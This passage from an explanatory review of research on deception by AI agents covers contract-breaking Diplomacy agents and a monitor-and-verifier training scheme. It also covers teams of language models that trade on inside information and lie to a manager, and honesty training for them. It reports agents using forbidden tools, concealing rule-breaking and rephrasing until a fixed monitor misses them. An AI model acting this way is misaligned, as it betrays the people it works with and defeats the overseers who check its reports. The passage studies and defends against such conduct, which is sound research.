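The researchers then made the contracts non-binding and introduced deviators, which accept a contract and break it when they expect to gain from doing so. The more sophisticated deviators won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their word and trusted others to do the same. Two defences reduced this advantage. Some agents stopped negotiating with anyone who had broken a contract with them. Others, called sanctioning agents, spent the rest of the game trying to make the deviator lose.

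A sanctioning agent picks the move with the highest value of

own chance of winning − α × deviator's chance of winning

with α set to 1. Suppose one move gives the agent a 20% chance of winning and the deviator 30%, while another gives them 17% and 15%. An agent that cared only about winning would choose the first. The sanctioning agent chooses the second and gives up three points of its own chance to take fifteen from the deviator.

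When most agents were sanctioning agents, habitual deviators won less often than the sanctioning agents did. Kramár and colleagues then tuned a deviator to exploit this defence. It kept every contract until the immediate gain from breaking one was large enough and its opponents were too weak to retaliate effectively. The table shows how the best version did against six sanctioning agents.

| Measure | Agreements not to attack | Agreements on exact moves |
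|---|---|---|
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of first betrayal | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a betrayal | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Games won after a betrayal | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Advantage in win rate over sanctioning agents | 1.7% | 1.0% |

The 1.7% advantage is relative, so in a seven-player game where everyone would otherwise win equally often, it adds only about a quarter of a percentage point to a player's chance of winning. The deviator waited until its opponents were weak, so its high win rate after a betrayal doesn't mean that the betrayal caused those wins.

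Sanctions address the incentive described by the influence account. They penalize broken promises but leave agents free to make offers and gain from cooperation. However, the threat weakens towards the end of the game, when little time remains to carry it out. The tuned deviator used the same tactic as human senders in the twenty-round game, who told the truth until the round that mattered most. It broke so few promises that counting them would make it look almost perfectly honest.

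Sanctions also require that the offence be visible. A Diplomacy player can compare a contract with the moves on the board, whereas the target in the war game may never learn that it spared a weak signaller. Punishing a deviator also hurts the punisher, so agents that kept learning might stop punishing. Kramár and colleagues found that their population of sanctioning agents was only close to an equilibrium. They suggest that repeated games against the same opponents, or a reputation system, might help sustain honesty. Their deviator adjusted only two thresholds, so an agent that could learn new ways of negotiating might have found a larger advantage.

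### Paying a monitor to find deception

According to the information account, an agent no longer benefits from deception if someone can check its signal. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language-model agents whose raters see the final result but not the steps that led to it. It adds two more models to training. A monitor reads the full record and reports either specific misconduct by the agent or that it found none. A verifier then checks the monitor's claim against the record.

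The monitor earns a point for a correct accusation, nothing for correctly clearing the agent, and loses a point for a false accusation or a missed deception. The agent receives

task reward − λ × verified deception

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Applied to the war game, this would leave a weak signaller with 2 − *d*λ for defending, where *d* is the probability that the monitor proves the bluff. Retreating earns 1, so the signaller is honest if *d*λ is above 1. The target doesn't need to see the signaller's type, and a strong signaller can influence it as before.

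Li and colleagues tested three small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on three tasks. In the role-playing task, the agent had a private log of its past wrongdoing and answered a user who asked about the consequences. In the search task, it could look up the correct answer with a tool it had been told it was not authorised to use. The shopping task also offered forbidden shortcuts. Each cell in the table gives results for Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, in that order.

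| Measure | Before training | Task reward only | With the trained monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing: deceptive answers (%) | 88.3, 80.9, 69.0 | 93.4, 76.7, 30.9 | 6.3, 9.4, 7.2 |
| Search: used the forbidden tool (%) | 0.2, 0.9, 0.1 | 99.7, 99.9, 100.0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Search: used it and hid this (%) | 0.1, 0.1, 0.0 | 14.6, 7.4, 5.2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Search: correct without the tool (%) | 15.8, 27.6, 33.2 | 0, 0, 0 | 38.2, 46.8, 47.4 |
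| Shopping: forbidden calls per episode | 5.17, 1.52, 1.38 | 1.02, 1.05, 1.16 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Shopping: success without shortcuts (%) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1.6, 0 | 67.2, 79.7, 85.9 |

Li and colleagues write that training on the task reward drove deception to nearly 100% "for all tasks". Their results show a rise to nearly 100% only in the search task, and that figure measures use of the forbidden tool. Agents had to name the source of each answer, and they concealed the tool in only 5% to 15% of episodes. In the rest, they broke the rule without hiding it. In role-playing, task training more than halved deception by Qwen3-8B, and in shopping, all three models made fewer forbidden calls after task training.

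The improvement with the monitor is much more consistent. Agents stopped using the forbidden tools and became better at both tasks without them. In role-playing, the evidence is weaker for Qwen3-8B than for the other models, because the reported ranges with and without the monitor overlap. Role-playing also fits the information account less well than the other tasks, because the model that scored the answers received the private log too. It had the evidence of wrongdoing and still tended to reward answers that concealed the wrongdoing.

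Training the monitor seems essential. When Li and colleagues kept it fixed and changed nothing else, agents used the forbidden search tool in 25% to 97% of episodes. They explain that an agent tries different wordings until one gets past the monitor, and the reward then reinforces that wording. A fixed monitor is like a target with a fixed policy. A trained monitor can adapt, and it can be less capable than the agent. A 3-billion-parameter monitor kept Qwen3-8B's deception in role-playing to 5.6% and its use of forbidden tools close to zero.

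Li and colleagues prove that if λ is large enough and the verifier is perfect, no equilibrium contains deception. A correct claim by the monitor should score at least one point more than an incorrect one. If the verifier can be wrong by up to ε in either direction, that gap could shrink to 1 − 2ε, but the monitor still has reason to be accurate as long as ε is below one half. Even then, λ has to be large enough to make up for deceptions that go unpunished.

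Their tests show that the method depends heavily on this condition. Without a simple check that the monitor's quotations appear in the record, the verifier approved about half of all false accusations, and the agent then used the forbidden search tool in almost every episode. With the complete design but a weaker verifier, the method still worked, although the estimated error of 0.485 was barely within the limit.

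The method therefore shifts the problem from the rater to gaps in the record. The monitor can expose only what the record contains, so it has nothing to quote if an agent acts outside the record or never collects the evidence that would incriminate it.

### Honesty training for teams

*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) left the game unchanged and retrained the agents. In a simulated trading firm, language models received inside information about a merger, decided whether to trade, reported their reasons to a manager and answered a follow-up question. They were not prompted to use the information or to hide it. Either one agent did the whole job, or three agents shared it, with one gathering information, one recommending a strategy and one making the trade.

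Across seven models, teams traded on the information in 68.2% of runs, compared with 35.4% for single agents. They also kept up a false account under questioning in 62.2% of runs, compared with 31.0%. Teams lied more often mostly because they traded more often. Among runs with an improper trade, the report was deceptive about 91% of the time for both teams and single agents.

Onyame and colleagues then trained the models in two stages. They first fine-tuned them on general examples of honest behaviour, none of which involved insider trading. Next they used distillation, in which one model learns to match another's outputs. The teacher was a small model that had received the honesty training and was kept fixed. Each student, often a much larger model, wrote its own responses, and training moved its probabilities for each next word or word fragment closer to the teacher's.

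| Persistent deception, share of all runs | Before | After fine-tuning | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agents | 31% | 16% | 6% |
| Teams | 62% | 30% | 15% |
| Teams under the most severe pressure | 87% | 51% | 28% |

The fall from 80% to 3% reported in the abstract comes from teams under the same severe pressure but with instructions to act ethically. Averaged over all the instructions, 28% of runs under that pressure still ended in sustained deception. Distillation did not always help. In one comparison using Llama-3.1-8B, with a high risk of detection, persistent deception was 12% after fine-tuning and 14% after distillation. The loss in ability was small, at most 3.2 percentage points on any of three standard tests.

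Much of the benefit seems to come from agents declining to trade. Fine-tuning reduced improper trades by teams from 68% to 37% of runs and deceptive reports from 62% to 32%, so the share of improper trades followed by a deceptive report fell only from about 91% to 86%. Declining to trade is a good outcome because it leaves the agent with nothing to hide, but it is different from learning to admit a trade.

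This remedy doesn't rely on any of the three accounts. The manager still knows less than the agents, who still have a reason to influence the manager and can still predict what the manager will believe. Training changes how the agents respond to that situation. It suits language models that learned deceptive habits in earlier training, but it doesn't protect against later training that rewards deception. Onyame and colleagues tested one simulated scenario with an automated judge. They did not then train the agents for profit, which would show whether the agents stay honest once deception is rewarded.
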